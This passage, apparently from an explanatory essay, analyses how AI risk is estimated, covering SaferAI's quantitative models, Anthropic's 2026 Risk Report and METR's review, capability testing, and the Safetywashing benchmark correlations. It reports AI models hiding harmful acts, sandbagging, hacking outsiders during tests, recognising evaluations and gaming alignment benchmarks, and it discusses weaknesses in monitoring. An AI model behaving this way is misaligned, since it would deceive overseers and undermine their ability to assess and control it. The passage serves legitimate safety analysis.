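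Coding and hacking benchmarks are also evidence only about the technical stages of an attack, not about how many people want to attack, whether a victim pays, or how soon the police intervene. The method treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues accept that easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. In the invented example, if doubling the chance of success also led to 50% more attempts, damage would triple.

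Defenders use AI too, which can lower the risk. A company can use the same AI model to find and fix its own weaknesses before criminals do, and if that halved the attackers' chance of success, the whole increase in the example would disappear. Experts using this method are asked to consider which defences would still work against a more capable AI model, but the benchmark score they see measures only the attacker's tool. A risk model that leaves out both extra attackers and better defenders may overestimate or underestimate the risk, and nobody can tell which from the risk model alone.

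Harms without precedent are the hardest to estimate. The third step of the method needs a baseline without AI, and loss of control has none because it can't happen without AI. For biological attacks, a long period without one at least puts an upper limit on the rate. If the chance of such an attack were 10% a year, there would be only about a 4% chance of going 30 years without one, so the true rate was probably lower. But that limit applies to years when AI was much weaker.

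The method probably also understates very large losses. Its ranges describe how unsure experts are about an average, and a few enormous attacks can account for much of the total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these attacks separately.

The researchers defend the approach mainly on the grounds that people can check a stated number and correct it. A company that says AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime can never be clearly wrong, but if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and damage stays flat, somebody has to find the mistake. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI saturates a benchmark called BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more of a certain kind of ransomware attack, enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. The researchers also want to publish predictions before uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task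 with and without AI.

This is a good reply for ransomware, which happens often enough for researchers to count attacks. Even there, they admit, crime figures and AI change at the same time, so it is hard to show that one caused the other. For a catastrophe that may happen once or never, researchers can check individual steps but not the final probability. Checking a step is still useful, because an uplift study with realistic tasks could show whether group A or group B estimated it more accurately, which debating the last row of the table could not.

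### When limited capability keeps the risk low

AI companies mostly argue about their own models in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to assess whether misaligned models might cause a catastrophe. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that if it exists in every setting, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A reader can't multiply these phrases to get a probability. If "somewhat likely" means 80%, safeguards fail 20% of the time, but if it means 60%, they fail 40% of the time.

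Anthropic rated this risk as "low". Its previous report rated it "very low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. METR's best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but it based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

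To cause a catastrophe through its own actions, a model must be able to cause one, tend to act that way, and get past the safeguards. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is able to hide a catastrophic act from its developer. The risk of a hidden catastrophic act is then at most 2%, even if the model would certainly try and no safeguard worked. If the chance is 90%, the risk could be anywhere between zero and 90%, depending on the model's propensities and the safeguards. A low capability score can therefore be reassuring by itself, but a high one is alarming only in combination with other evidence.

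The trend in capability therefore matters more when low capability is the main reason for thinking a model safe. If METR had found the alignment training convincing, a more capable model trained the same way might have been about as safe. Because it didn't, each improvement in capability removes part of the reason for calling the risk low. The review covered July's models, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since.

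A low score is reassuring only if the test was hard enough and the testers drew out everything the model could do. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's report, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR based its judgment on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as the test results.

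Anthropic has a similar problem. The same security blogger reports that its best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting that such abilities were getting harder to measure as they improved. Fewer tests can now show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, even as that question becomes more urgent.

SaferAI's method depends on this too. If testers miss some of a model's abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that uses its scores is too low. Murray and colleagues expect that in a large enough set of risk models, the probability of this error would matter more than any other parameter.

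Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This doubt greatly weakens a finding of low risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the company would report "low" 90% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A report of "low" should then reduce the 20% only to about 14%. If the company would have reported "low" just 10% of the time when the risk was high, the same report should reduce it to under 3%. METR (2026) had raised a similar doubt in March, when it disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report mainly about how likely the company's alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model.

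Outsiders know even less about the safeguards. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on some examples that the company left out of the public version. Anthropic also disclosed in the risk report that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, a gap that no measure of capability would have revealed.

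The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or stopped its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Evidence about a model's propensities is also usually more open to dispute than a test score. After Claude models hacked outsiders during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes the letter. The models' skill at hacking would be the same whether the cause was the misconfiguration or misaligned goals.

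### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

If capability scores leave out propensities, an obvious remedy is to test for safety directly. Many benchmarks are described as safety tests, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether they measured anything new.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using twelve ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The score was the weighted combination of results that best separated the models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. Then they checked whether each safety benchmark put the models in the same order. In the table, 100% would mean an identical order and 0% no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety:

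| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right and wrong | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people of different groups alike | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |

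For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved like two more tests of general ability. A developer could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice.

The benchmarks at the bottom of the table test what a model does, whereas ETHICS tests what it knows. A model can know that people disapprove of flattery and still flatter them. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction cautiously, because they found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability. For example, calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and one common measure of it had a 20% correlation with accuracy while another had 95.5%. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark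 good, since the benchmark may measure nothing of interest.

Capability and ETHICS scores largely measured the same thing, so a person who saw both rise in those years might have concluded, without good evidence, that safety was keeping up.

Those models are now far out of date, and developers rely more on tests that put a model in a realistic situation and record how it behaves. On such tests, Kaplan's four Claude models looked less misaligned the stronger their pretraining was, though that exact order would occur by chance one time in 24. Some of the pattern may also come from models recognising the tests. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that this recognition may happen more often than the company believes.

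Training can cause the same confusion. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game them. Correlations like those of 2024 can't resolve this, because a model that has learned to behave well could get the same score as one that has learned to spot the test.
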